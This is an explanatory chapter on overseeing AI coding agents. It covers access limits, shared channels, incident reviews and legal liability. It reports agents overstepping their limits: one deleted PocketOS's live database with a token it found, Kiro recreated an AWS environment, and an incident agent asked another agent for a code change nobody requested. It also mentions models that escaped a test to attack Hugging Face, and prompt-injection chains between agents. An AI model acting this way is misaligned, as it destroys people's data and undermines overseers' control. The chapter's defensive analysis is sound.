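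### A private session and a shared channel

When an engineer runs an agent in a private session, she can see its commands and redirect it, but her colleagues usually see only the pull request. If she let it read customers' bank details during the session, they have no easy way to find out. Only 20% of Wu and colleagues' respondents kept logs of agents' actions or audited them.

Everyone in a Slack channel can see what Anthropic's agent, Claude Tag, is doing and steer it, according to Cat Wu, who leads product for Claude Code. She told Fortune (2026) that Claude Code, by contrast, is "very single player". Each channel has one Claude that deals with everyone there, so a colleague can pick up a conversation that somebody else started (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Tag*).

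More people can follow the work this way, though perhaps in less detail. In an example from Anthropic's *Claude Tag*, a colleague asks Claude to find out why the product has slowed down. Claude posts a checklist and marks off completed steps, such as comparing two versions of the code. The checklist shows colleagues how far Claude has got, but not which commands it ran. Claude Tag also uses auto mode, so a classifier checks Claude's actions and the people in the channel mostly advise or observe.

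In Willison's *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (2026), Cat Wu describes asking Claude Tag for a first version of a feature and a recording of it in use. She then brings in a designer to adjust the feature and an engineer to finish it. By July 2026, Claude Tag accounted for 65% of the product engineering team's pull requests. Staff still preferred Claude Code for their most complex tasks, which need close back-and-forth with the agent.

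Letting everyone steer the agent can cause conflicts. Suppose the invoicing company runs its migration in a shared channel, and the engineer tells the agent to keep the old due dates for a month. A colleague in customer support, tired of seeing two dates on every invoice, tells it to delete the old ones. Cat Wu said her team was still working out the social dynamics of steering the same session, but that people picked up norms by watching one another. Learning norms this way is easier at the company that builds the product. The invoicing company should name one person for each task who can change its scope, and let anyone ask the agent to stop.

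A colleague's instruction can also outlast the task. If someone tells Claude Tag to investigate outages but not warnings, it remembers that preference for everyone in the channel. An engineer who joins later may not know about it, so the team should review these preferences from time to time.

Thariq Shihipar, who works on Claude Code, told Willison that working in the open also teaches people to use the agent and reduces careless work, because colleagues see how they use it. This could replace some of the learning that teams lose when fewer people review code. But if ten people can watch an agent, each may assume that someone else is watching. Anthropic's *Claude Tag now reads even more of the room* says that in most channels the agent should respond to most messages by "saying nothing". That means fewer interruptions, but it also gives people fewer reasons to check what the agent is doing.

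For the migration, the engineer could post the plan in the channel, where someone might remember the reminder emails, and then run the conversion in a private session, where nobody else can redirect the agent halfway through.

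## What should an agent be able to reach?

Permissions limit the damage an agent can do even when nobody is watching it. An engineer who leaves an agent converting invoices overnight, for example, can't correct it until morning. If the agent can change only a copy of the database, she can undo its worst mistake by making a new copy, but the company could lose its records if the agent can also change the live database.

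### An employee, a contractor and an agent

Suppose one of the invoicing company's engineers has worked there for six years. She can read all the code, release new versions and log in to the live database, because each of these has been part of her job at some point. The company knows the contractor who fixed the time-zone fault less well, so it gives him less access. He can change one codebase but can't open the live database, and his account closes when his contract ends.

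By that reasoning, an agent in its first week should get less access than the contractor. It often gets as much as the engineer, because she starts it on her own computer, where it can open her files and use any access tokens saved in them. (A token is a string of characters that a program presents in place of a password.) The agent can therefore release new versions, as she can, even though nobody decided that it should be able to.

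Least privilege is the rule that a person or program gets only the permissions its job needs, "and not a smidge more", as diffuser puts it in *Zero Trust, Zero Citations*. An agent fixing the time-zone fault needs to read the code, write to a branch and run the tests. It doesn't need access to customers' bank details or the system that releases new versions.

The same newsletter describes a newer idea, least agency, which the security organisation OWASP promotes. Least agency limits what an agent may do with its access and sets how closely a person supervises it. According to ForkLog, Anthropic's security guide includes limits on how often an agent may act. For example, an agent that tidies up test invoices needs permission to delete them, but the company could cap deletions at 50 an hour. If the agent misunderstood the task, it could delete only 50 invoices before someone had a chance to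 notice.

### The database at PocketOS

PocketOS makes reservation and payment software for car rental companies. A coding agent deleted the company's live database on 24 April 2026, according to the AI Incident Database's *PocketOS*. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS's founder, Crane, describes the deletion in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

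The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment when it found that some login details didn't match. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosts PocketOS's systems. To do so, it searched for a token and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created that token to add and remove web addresses, but Railway accepted it for every kind of operation, including deletion. The deletion took nine seconds and erased the live data along with the backups, which Railway kept in the same volume.

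The next morning, people arrived to collect their cars and the rental companies had no record of them. The latest backup Crane could restore was three months old, so he spent the day helping customers rebuild bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway later recovered the data, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data*.

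Crane says Railway didn't offer narrower tokens. Railway's Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says it did, but accepts that the steps for creating a token didn't make the choice obvious. The narrower tokens he lists for teams' own scripts work in only one workspace, project or environment. That limit may not have been enough here, because a token for managing the live product's web addresses has to work on the live product, and could presumably still have deleted its storage. PocketOS needed a token that could only change web addresses.

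Railway required neither a delay nor a confirmation when a program sent it a request to delete a volume directly. The program's request deleted the volume immediately, while anyone who deleted one on Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it. Railway has since applied the 48-hour delay to direct requests and delayed the deletion of backups. It is also reconsidering how customers create tokens.

### Why an instruction is not a limit

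PocketOS had given its agent written safety rules. When Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, it listed rules it had broken, including one against destructive "git commands" that the user hadn't requested. Git is a program that tracks versions of code. Deleting storage at Railway isn't a git command, so the rule, read literally, didn't cover it.

A better-worded rule would still have been only an instruction. A model usually follows instructions, but the task, the files and the latest error message also influence what it does. Crane calls the instructions that vendors give their agents "advisory, not enforcing". A separate program enforces permissions and refuses any request they don't allow, regardless of the model's reasoning.

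Suppose an agent follows a rule 99.9% of the time, and the rule matters in 1,000 situations a year. If the failures are independent, the chance of at least one breach in a year is 1 − 0.999^1,000, or about 63%. That risk may be acceptable for a rule about naming files but not for one about deleting the database.

Newer models may break such rules less often, but they still make serious mistakes. Antipov (2026) reports in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* that Claude Opus 5 mistook a developer's live system for a test one and destroyed the database, and that backups saved only part of the data.

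Technical limits can fail too. Anthropic writes that it has put most of its engineering effort into limiting what agents can do, and that many of its most surprising security failures have involved those limits. Railway's token was a technical limit, but it was useless because it allowed everything.

### The outage at Amazon

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, had an outage in December 2025 that also involved excessive access, though Amazon and the Financial Times disagree about the cause. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises the newspaper's account, which came from four people familiar with the matter. Engineers let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, change a system that customers use. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours. AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the engineer using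 them and gave them the same permissions. The engineers also didn't need a second person's approval, which such changes normally require.

Amazon replied in a public statement that the cause was "misconfigured access controls", not AI. It said the outage was limited to one of its 39 regions and to Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they spend, and that no customers had asked about it. According to The Decoder, Amazon also said that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected" and that Kiro asks for authorisation by default. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* notes that Amazon neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro had deleted the environment. The Financial Times also reported a second outage involving a different Amazon AI tool, but Amazon calls the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false".

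The two accounts largely agree that an engineer's role allowed more access than it should have. Amazon has since trained its staff and now requires peer review for access to live systems. The new requirement suggests that nobody else had to approve what the engineer did. Peer review adds that check but doesn't necessarily narrow the role. Kyler Middleton, an engineer at the healthcare technology company Veradigm, told TechTarget that engineers generally shouldn't be able to run commands on live systems at all.

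An unused permission is more dangerous when an agent has it, although Amazon is right that a person or an ordinary script with the same role could have caused the outage. A script does only what somebody wrote it to do, and an engineer might have permission to delete something for years without considering deletion as a way to fix a fault, but an agent may try any available action that seems to solve the problem. A company should therefore remove the permissions its engineers don't need before its agents inherit them.

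Three months later, after a series of outages, Amazon gave a similar explanation for one of the incidents it discussed. The company said its systems let a user error have "broader impact than it should have" (Fortune, 2026).

### How Anthropic limits its agents

Anthropic tries to keep valuable credentials away from its agents. The agents write code on temporary remote virtual machines, separate from the keys and accounts for Anthropic's live systems. Clinton (2026) writes in *Zero risk isn't the job* that the environment where an agent runs should never hold "a credential worth stealing". In remote sessions of Claude Cowork, an Anthropic product for office work, the agent sends requests to connected services without a token, and a separate server adds the token and forwards the requests. If PocketOS had worked this way, its agent would have found no usable credential when it searched the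 files.

The list of permitted internet addresses limits the harm from prompt injection. An attacker may still try to steal code through a service on the list, so Anthropic keeps the list short and monitors it. The list probably wouldn't have protected PocketOS, since a company that hosts its product at Railway would have reason to include Railway.

An agent with an ongoing job at Anthropic gets an account for that job alone, with the minimum permissions. When an employee runs an agent on her own laptop, it uses her credentials and she answers for the result. Clinton warns against combining the two, so that an agent acts under a person's identity in systems that the person isn't watching. Bashi's agents did this when they approved changes through the technical lead's account.

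Before approving a new agent, Clinton's team asks four questions:

1. Does it read anything an outsider could have written?
2. What can it do, and under whose identity?
3. How much harm could it do if it went wrong?
4. Can the company see what it does and tell its actions from a person's?

### The agent that asked another agent

Anthropic's incident-response agent did well on all four. It could post on Slack, create new documents and read the live system's logs, which contained no personal data. It read nothing from outside the company, and a central security log recorded everything it did. The worst outcome the team could think of was the agent posting mildly sensitive log lines in a channel that few people could open.

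In November 2025, Anthropic moved the agent from Claude Opus 4 to Opus 4.5 without changing its tools, permissions or instructions. During an incident, the agent found the cause of the fault before the on-call engineer arrived. In its reasoning logs, which the team read afterwards, the agent noted that it had done what it was asked, that nobody was there, and that it could try to fix the problem.

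The incident-response agent had no permission to change code, but another agent on Slack could write changes and submit them for review. The first agent messaged the second to ask for a fix, although nobody had told it to, and the second agent wrote one. A person reviewed the pull request before it went into the live system.

In the other account, Clinton says that the agent asked for the fix to be pushed and that a human review gate "caught" this. Together, the two accounts suggest that a person reviewed the fix at the gate, could have stopped it, and let it through. The fix may well have been good. The outcome was harmless because the second agent couldn't put code into the live system by itself.

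Every permission had worked as Anthropic set it, yet the agent had caused a code change that its own permissions ruled out. Its permission to post on Slack, which had looked harmless on the team's list, also let it request code changes, because an agent that could make them was reading the messages. Clinton concludes that a company must count an agent's access to other agents as part of its access. The company should also set limits on the agent's actions rather than rely on instructions or assumptions about what the model can do. A model upgrade is therefore a good time to recheck an agent's access, even if nobody has changed its permissions.

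A company can work out an agent's full reach by listing what the agent can do itself, then adding what each agent it can message would do on request. The company then repeats this for the agents those agents can message, until the list stops growing. Suppose the invoicing company has a support agent that reads customers' emails and posts summaries in a channel, and a coding agent that reads the channel and submits pull requests. Neither agent can both read the emails and change the code, but an attacker could email a planted instruction, the support agent could repeat it in a summary, and the coding agent could act on it. ForkLog reports that Anthropic's guide warns of similar chains, in which individually safe tools become risky in combination.

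The example also shows a weakness in the first of the four questions. Clinton's team counted internal Slack messages as trusted, which is reasonable as long as only employees write them. Once agents that read outside material can post there too, a message may contain an outsider's words.

Banning messages between agents would prevent this, but Anthropic found them useful, and its agents now routinely ask one another for fixes. They do it in channels that people can read, and a person still reviews the code. The invoicing company could copy this. But if it lets low-risk changes merge without a person's approval, any agent that can message the coding agent can get such a change into the product. The company could therefore also require a person's approval for any change that another agent requests.

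### Agents as insiders

Anthropic treats its agents as "a new type of insider threat". An insider threat is someone who misuses legitimate access, such as an employee who copies the customer list before leaving. Passwords and firewalls don't stop insiders, because the company has given them access. Security teams instead limit what each person can open and look for unusual behaviour. Clinton recommends the same for agents, and says an agent that departs from its users' intent is indistinguishable from an insider attack.

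The comparison is useful because it doesn't depend on motive. The agent at PocketOS was apparently trying to fix a login problem, but the company lost its database just as if a resentful employee had deleted it.

But agents act much faster than human insiders. Clinton cites a Ponemon Institute finding that organisations took an average of 67 days to contain an insider incident, and argues that companies must learn to respond to agents within minutes. At Anthropic, every tool call, automated approval and message between agents goes to the central log, which raises alerts when an agent behaves unexpectedly.

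Responding within minutes would be quick enough to stop an agent that is slowly copying files or submitting odd changes. At PocketOS the deletion was over in nine seconds, so Crane would have learned of it sooner from an alert but saved nothing. Monitoring can't replace limits on actions that are both fast and permanent.

### What tight limits cost

An agent that can't reach anything useful isn't worth having. Suppose one Brazilian customer's invoices are still wrong after the time-zone fix, because of an odd setting in that customer's record. An agent without access to live data could spend hours on the code and never find the cause. The engineer would have to look up the record, paste it into the task and wait for the agent's next request.

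Limits on agents can also make a company less safe if they annoy people enough to work around them. Clinton writes that when security teams refuse to allow agents, employees connect them anyway, with no logs and usually no way to switch them off. An engineer tired of looking up records for an agent might save her own database password where the agent can find it, giving it full access despite the company's rules.

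Withholding some permissions creates more work for engineers than withholding others. Suppose the invoicing company's agents need to read live records for five tickets a week and change them for one. If an engineer does these steps herself, at ten minutes each, the reading takes about 43 hours a year and the changes take about nine. Suppose also that losing the database would create 1,000 hours of work. Making the changes herself is worth the nine hours if it lowers the yearly chance of that loss by at least 0.9 percentage points, which seems plausible given what happened at PocketOS. Doing the reading herself wouldn't lower that chance, because an agent that can only read records can't delete them. It could still leak them, so the company might let it see due dates and time zones but not bank details.

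Writing code needs even less access. Anthropic's agents write much of its code on machines separated from its live systems. Anthropic has a large security team and makes the agents itself, so a small company would find this separation harder to set up. But Anthropic's experience is evidence that agents can do a lot of programming without passwords to live systems.

Some jobs don't need an agent. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with agencies in four other countries, recommends considering lower-risk solutions for repetitive tasks, or dropping the tasks if they have little value. Crane had created his token to add web addresses for new customers, a job simple enough for an ordinary script.

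### Limits that cost little

Test copies of a system let an agent make mistakes safely, and most software teams already have them. PocketOS's agent was working in one, but it could reach a token that also worked on the live system. A test copy protects the company only if nothing in it gives access to the live system. The invoicing company should also replace the customers' bank details in its test copy with invented ones, so that the real ones can't leak from there.

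Short-lived credentials help with forgotten tokens. If Crane's token had expired an hour after he created it, it would probably have been useless by the time the agent found it. Railway now offers agents a connection that keeps no tokens on the user's disk. The user logs in through a browser and chooses which projects the agent can reach, and the tokens expire soon afterwards. Expiry doesn't help if the agent makes its mistake before the token expires, so the token should also allow as little as possible.

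A company can sometimes take away an action completely. Clinton suggests that anyone who fears losing the live database should remove deletion from the agent's list of actions. This works if the list is the agent's only way to act. He acknowledges that agents such as Claude Code, which can run commands on an engineer's computer, have more freedom. The agent at PocketOS didn't use a prepared list of safe actions either, and sent its request straight to Railway.

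Delayed deletion probably gives the most protection for the least trouble of these limits. Abdelwahab's advice is to "make the destructive thing slow" and recovery fast. Keeping deleted data for 48 hours takes some storage but hardly interrupts anyone, because people rarely need data to disappear at once. It also protects against engineers' mistakes. Crane wants services to go further and require a confirmation that an agent can't give, such as a reply to a text message. A company might delete a whole database twice a year, and confirming it would take somebody a few minutes.

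Delay works less well for information that leaves the company. If an agent emails one customer's bank details to another, nobody can get them back. If an agent handles email and also reads material from the web, Clinton recommends letting it write drafts that a person must review before sending. The invoicing company could make an exception for its standard payment reminders if the agent can choose only which invoice to mention and the system takes the address from the customer's record.

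## Who answers when an agent's work causes harm?

Reviews and access limits won't stop every fault. Suppose Marta, an engineer at the invoicing company, notices that some invoices show amounts with three decimal places. She gives an agent a ticket to fix this and goes home. Overnight the agent changes a shared rounding function, and the product starts rounding tax on each line of an invoice instead of on the total. On three lines of $10.03 each, a 20% tax comes to $6.03 instead of $6.02.

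Every test passes. In the morning her colleague Tom reads the change for ten minutes and approves it. Ruth, who looks after the tax code, never sees it, because the rounding function is in a folder that nobody owns. Six weeks later a customer's accountant finds the error. By then 40,000 invoices have gone out with the wrong tax. Customers want the company to pay for correcting their tax returns.

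When an agent's work causes harm, somebody has to answer for it, which can mean explaining what happened, putting it right or bearing the cost. Habit, employment and contracts mostly determine who has these duties when a person writes the code, but the company has to assign them when an agent does.

| | An employee wrote the change | A contractor wrote it | An agent wrote it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explaining | She remembers what she meant and can answer questions | He can too, if he is still under contract or willing to take a call | The log shows what it did, and people have to work out why |
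| Putting it right | She or her team fixes it as part of the job | The contract may oblige him to fix it at his own expense | It can write the fix, but a person has to ask for that and check it |
| Bearing the cost | Her employer pays, and she may lose some standing or, in a bad case, her job | He pays as far as the contract provides, perhaps through insurance | The company that used it pays, unless it can recover money from the vendor |

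An agent may be better than a person at part of the repair, such as recalculating 40,000 invoices, but it can't bear any of the cost.

### The incident review

Software teams usually hold an incident review to explain what went wrong, with a meeting and a written report. Many teams make the review blameless, a practice software companies took from aviation and medicine. Participants assume their colleagues acted sensibly on what they knew at the time, and they look for causes in the system. "Tom approved a bad change" isn't a useful finding, because another reviewer with the same ten minutes would probably have approved it too.

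There is a practical reason not to punish Tom. Only he knows that he looked at the test results and skimmed the function. If he expects punishment, he will say he reviewed it carefully, and the company will work on the wrong problem. Marta has to feel equally safe before she admits that she wrote the ticket in two minutes.

An open discussion would probably reveal several causes. The ticket mentioned decimal places but not tax. No test included an invoice where the two rounding methods give different results. The function had no owner, and Tom had a queue of other changes to read. The company can do something about each of these.

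The agent doesn't need protection from blame, but its explanations of its own actions can be unreliable. If Marta asks it in the morning why it changed the tax, it may only infer a plausible reason, and her wording can influence the answer. PocketOS's agent, for example, confessed to breaking a rule that didn't literally cover the deletion. An angry team may accept such a confession too easily because it sounds candid.

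The log of the agent's commands and edits is better evidence than the notes it wrote before acting, which may leave out whatever mattered most. The explanation it gives afterwards is weaker still, and is best treated as a guess that the team can test.

Suppose the agent's explanation is that it rounded each line because the ticket didn't mention tax. The team can run the original ticket 20 times, then 20 more times with an added sentence about how the product rounds tax. If the fault appears in 14 of the original runs and one of the runs with the added sentence, the missing sentence was probably a cause. If it appears equally often in both sets, the explanation was wrong.

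A team can also end its investigation too early by concluding that "the agent made a mistake". That conclusion has the same weakness as "human error", and it is more tempting because it doesn't embarrass anyone on the team.

### Marta, Tom or Ruth?

Even a blameless review needs someone to collect the facts and make sure the repairs are completed. The company could give this job to the person who assigned the task, the person who approved the change or the owner of that part of the code.

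If the rule names whoever gave the task, Marta answers. She knows what she wanted, she can open the agent's log, and she could have written a better ticket. She also decides how many agents to run, so the rule gives her a reason not to run more than she can follow. But she works on exports and doesn't know the tax code well enough to lead the repair. The rule also fails when an alert or another agent started the work. Even when a person started it, she may be able to explain little of what happened. In Harvard Magazine's *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*, Jordi Weinstock of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center describes an agent that splits a task among thousands of sub-agents, so that nobody can easily reconstruct the chain of decisions.

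Holding the approver accountable is convenient, because the platform already records which account approved each change. Tom also had the last chance to stop the change. However, he hadn't asked for it and had little time to read it. If he alone answers for it, Marta has less reason to check the agent's work before she passes it on, and Tom has a reason to refuse anything unfamiliar. This rule also leaves nobody accountable for changes that merge without a person's approval.

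Ruth is the best person to lead the repair. She understands tax rounding, and she will still be responsible for that code in six weeks, whoever started or approved the change. But she didn't know about the change, so it would be unfair to blame her. An ownership rule might not identify her, since the agent edited a shared function outside her files. The rule works only if every file has an owner and owners can block changes.

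The company can divide these duties among several people. Marta can explain the task, Tom can say what he checked, and Ruth can lead the repair and add the missing test. If the company wants a single name for each change, the owner is the best choice, because every fault is in some file, but not every change has a person who gave the task or approved the result.

### How Linux and LLVM assign responsibility

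Open-source projects have a harder problem because they accept code from people they have never met. Two large projects have written rules that make whoever submits code responsible for it.

Each change to the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, carries a "Signed-off-by" line, in which the contributor certifies that they have the right to submit the code under the project's licence. The kernel's *AI Coding Assistants* policy bars agents from adding that line, because only humans can legally make the certification. It also requires the human submitter to review all AI-generated code and take full responsibility for the contribution. That responsibility is broader than the certification, which covers where the code came from but not whether it works.

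The policy also requires agents that look for bugs to try to reproduce any bug that isn't trivial, write a fix and test it. If an agent couldn't build or test something, it must say so, because maintainers were wasting too much time on unverified reports. It must never send anything itself. A note such as "not tested on invoices with several taxed lines" might have led Tom straight to the rounding fault, though the agent would have had to recognise that gap in its testing.

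Until October 2026, contributors also had to add an "Assisted-by" label to code that AI helped write. LinuxStans' *Linux Kernel Quits Making Devs Admit AI Use. Linus Explains* (2026) reports that only about 10% of 18,533 changes in one development cycle carried the label, while one maintainer guessed that roughly 90% of contributors used language models. Some contributors had never read the rule, and others feared a backlash. In July, Corbet had noted in *coding-assistants* (2026), a message to other kernel developers, that at least one maintainer was removing the labels before accepting changes.

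Laurent Pinchart, a kernel developer, objected to dropping the label without a replacement. He argued that a rule makes the project's expectations clear even if some people break it. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, replied that he expects people "to understand what they are doing", whatever tools they use. The sign-off probably works better than the label did because contributors need it to get a change accepted, whereas the label relied on people volunteering information that might count against them. A company doesn't need such a label if its agents have their own accounts.

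The other project, LLVM, makes software for building compilers. It still asks for a label on contributions with substantial AI-generated content, but its other rules are stricter than the kernel's. Contributors must read everything an AI has produced before asking anyone else to review it, and they should be able to answer questions about it. The contributor "is always the author and is fully accountable". LLVM bans agents that act in its online spaces without human approval, except for a bot that maintains build files. *Add human-in-the-loop policy for tool-assisted contributions*, the note that accompanied the rule, attributes it to a rise in nuisance contributions made with language models during 2025.

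Under LLVM's rule, Marta's agent couldn't have opened its pull request overnight. She would have had to read the rounding function in the morning and be ready to explain it to Tom. She might still have missed the effect on tax, but two people would have looked at the code. The company would lose some of the time that agents save, and that loss matters more to a business than to a project that already receives more code than its volunteers can read.

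"Full responsibility" in these policies means explaining the code and fixing it. It doesn't include paying for harm, because both projects' licences disclaim any warranty. At LLVM, moderators may lock the conversation if a contributor ignores the rule, and Torvalds suggested giving low priority to people who don't know the kernel. A company with paying customers also has to know who will pay for the harm.

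### Employees, contractors and agents in law

Under vicarious liability, an employer generally has to pay when an employee wrongfully harms someone in the course of their work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. The usual justification is that the employer directs the work, profits from it and can insure against the harm.

A company that hires an independent contractor is not usually liable in this way for the contractor's wrongs, though there are exceptions, and the company may itself be at fault if it chose or instructed the contractor badly. The contractor's obligations to the company depend largely on their contract, which might require the contractor to correct faults without charge, pay for losses up to a limit and carry insurance.

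An agent fits neither arrangement because it isn't a legal person. Nobody can employ it in the legal sense, make a contract with it or sue it. The difference mattered in July 2026, when OpenAI's models escaped from a test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Straits Times' *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?* quotes Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston. He wrote that OpenAI would be liable if a human employee had broken in, but that the law treats an agent "very differently, at least for now".

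Someone harmed by an agent would therefore probably have to show that a company was itself negligent, meaning it failed to take reasonable care against harm it could have foreseen. That is harder than showing that an employee did something wrong at work.

The invoicing company's customers may not need to prove negligence, because they have a contract with the company. If the company promised correct invoices, it has broken that promise whoever wrote the code, and what it owes depends on the contract's terms and limits. The legal status of agents matters more to a company like Hugging Face, which was harmed by a test it had no part in.

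### Air Canada's chatbot

In a small Canadian case, a tribunal dealt with a company that tried to avoid responsibility for its software. After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It told him he could apply within 90 days of his ticket being issued, even if he had already travelled. He booked two flights at full price. Air Canada then refused the refund because its policy, on a page the chatbot had linked to, ruled out applications after the trip.

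In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued before the Civil Resolution Tribunal that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers took this to imply that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity" responsible for its own actions, which he called "a remarkable submission". He found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website, that Air Canada hadn't taken reasonable care to make it accurate, and that customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another. He ordered the airline to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, including 650.88 in damages.

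Companies shouldn't read too much into this decision, which came from a tribunal that handles small claims in British Columbia. In a message to fellow legal scholars titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, Hedley (2024) called it a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis. Air Canada also failed to submit the contract terms it relied on, so Rivers never had to decide whether such terms could have protected the airline. He held the airline liable for its own lack of care and didn't treat the chatbot like an employee.

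A German court reached a similar result in June 2026 when it held Google liable for its AI search summaries. The court rejected Google's defence that users can check the answers themselves, according to *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026). Both cases make it unlikely that the invoicing company could escape liability by blaming its agent, but they concern what a company's software told the public, not code that an agent wrote.

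### What the vendor will pay

After compensating its customers, the invoicing company might try to recover the money from the agent's vendor, but it may get little or nothing. *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), an article by the American law firm Dickinson Wright, reports that one of the biggest builders of AI agents has updated its commercial terms to make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. The bank JPMorgan also leaves its clients to bear the losses that its AI agent causes, according to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026).

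Vendors' contracts also commonly cap their liability at an amount based on what the customer has paid. Suppose the invoicing company pays $24,000 a year for its agents, the rounding fault costs it $150,000, and the contract caps the vendor's liability at a year's fees. The company would bear at least $126,000 of the loss, and all $150,000 if the terms make the customer solely responsible for mistakes.

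An indemnity is a promise to cover claims that other people bring. The indemnities that vendors offer for AI output typically concern intellectual property. One could help if a rival claimed that the agent had copied its code, but probably not if customers complained about their tax. Some contracts also require the customer to indemnify the vendor.

The company could have negotiated with a contractor, who might have agreed to a higher liability limit for a higher fee or shown proof of insurance. A ten-engineer company is unlikely to get a large vendor to change its standard terms, so it should ask its own insurer in advance whether its policy covers faults in code that an agent wrote.

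### The new European rules on defective products

*Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), the new Product Liability Directive, makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof that anyone was careless. The injured person has to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused them damage. The directive explicitly counts software as a product.

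The new EU Product Liability Directive covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The 9 December date that lawyers often quote is therefore the first day it applies, and also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. The 1985 directive continues to apply to earlier products. A correction in May 2026 fixed the new directive's wording on the start date, but The Legal 500's *Cross-border Class Actions, Collective Redress, And The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) still describes the rules as covering products marketed "after December 9". It also reports that national preparations are uneven, with Germany well advanced and Spain at an early stage.

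The invoicing company would count as the manufacturer of its own product, whether a person or an agent wrote the code. It couldn't exclude its liability to an injured person by contract. It also couldn't avoid liability by showing that the product was sound when first sold, if the defect came from a software update under its control.

But its customers probably couldn't use the directive to claim for the wrong tax. Only people, not companies, have a right to compensation, although others such as insurers can take over or bring their claims. The directive covers only death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property that isn't used exclusively for professional purposes, and the loss of data that isn't used professionally. A self-employed customer would count as a person but would have lost only money, which the directive doesn't cover on its own.

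The result could be different for a hobbyist using a coding agent. If a defective agent deleted her family photographs, she might have a claim against its maker, since the agent itself is software. PocketOS, which lost a business database, would have had no such claim.

Where the directive does apply, a court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence, and if the company fails to do so, the court presumes that the product was defective. People have three years to claim from when they knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and who was liable, usually within an overall limit of ten years. A company that keeps its agents' transcripts for only 30 days may struggle to rebut a claim made in the fourth year.

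The directive excludes free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity, so the kernel's volunteers aren't liable under it. A company that builds their code into a commercial product may still be liable for it, according to The Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A "Product"* (2026). The same article says that Britain's Law Commission proposed similar treatment of software and AI in October 2026, but that the law there hasn't changed.

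### What no court has decided

No court seems to have ruled on who pays when a coding agent's faulty change harms a company's customers. Ordinary contract law will probably settle most such disputes, and many will end privately. The bigger legal gap concerns agents that harm strangers. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said his company had no plans to sue OpenAI, which means the attack may never lead to a ruling.

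American law makes unauthorised access to computers an offence, but the main federal statute requires intent. The Indian Express' *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?* cites law firms that say no court has considered how to determine intent when an AI program, rather than a person, causes the intrusion. In August 2026 an American appeals court found that Amazon was unlikely to win a claim under that statute against Perplexity, whose agents had accessed Amazon customers' accounts. Those agents were acting for human users, so the ruling doesn't cover an agent that breaks in on its own.

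Negligence claims may become easier to win. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told AFP that OpenAI could point to the lack of precedent if someone sued it, but that later defendants would struggle to call such an attack unforeseeable. The same reasoning could apply to companies that only use agents. After the PocketOS deletion, an engineer who leaves a powerful token where an agent can find it will have trouble claiming that the result was unforeseeable.

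Legislators may act before the courts do. Dickinson Wright describes a bill that US senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced in October 2026. It would expose the builders of agents and the businesses that run them to civil and criminal liability when the agents hack something. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that lawmakers in the European Parliament are split over whether to bring back separate AI liability rules.

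According to Mondaq's *Italy's Evolving AI Framework*, anyone harmed by an AI system in Italy has, since 30 September 2026, been able to claim directly from liability insurers and rely on a presumption that the system caused the harm, though the defendant may rebut it. It isn't clear whether harm from an invoice counts as harm "by an AI system" when the AI only wrote the code that calculated the invoice.

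### Blame without control

Ruth might object to having her name on agents' changes. If agents submit 30 changes a week to her files, she can't examine them all properly, yet managers and customers will blame her when one fails. The manager who told everyone to double their output may not appear in the record.

The reply is that nobody checks the work unless a named person is responsible for it. Marta can assume that Tom will look, Tom can assume that the tests cover tax, and the folder with the rounding function can go without an owner for years. LLVM had managed without a formal policy until language models made it easy to submit code that nobody had read. Requiring a human author at least gives reviewers somebody to question.

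The evidence supports Ruth's position more than this reply. GitHub approvals already carry an account name, yet silent approvals doubled at the company that He and colleagues studied. In Choudhuri and colleagues' survey, feeling accountable had no clear effect on developers' willingness to waive their approval. Neither finding shows what would happen if a company removed the names, which might be worse. But both suggest that naming the approver can't make up for a lack of time to review.

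Weinstock and two Harvard colleagues propose treating AI systems somewhat as medieval English law treated dogs. As Harvard Magazine describes it, an owner answers for a dangerous dog, and the riskiest AI systems are regulated most closely. It is fair to hold an owner responsible for bites she didn't choose because she can keep the dog on a lead or decide not to have one.

By that standard, Ruth should answer for agents' changes to the tax code only if she can refuse them, limit how many arrive each week and stop an agent that keeps causing trouble. If only her manager has those powers, the record should name the manager. In either case, the company should pay for honest mistakes, and only someone who knowingly broke a rule, for example by approving a change without reading it, should face personal consequences.

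Ruth also needs enough time to use her powers. With five hours a week and half an hour for each change, she can examine ten of the 30. The company can merge fewer changes, appoint more owners or accept the risk of merging the other 20 without her review. If it accepts the risk, people can use her name on those 20 to see whom to call, but the company shouldn't present it to an auditor or a customer as evidence that she checked them.

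## How should an agent earn, keep and lose autonomy?

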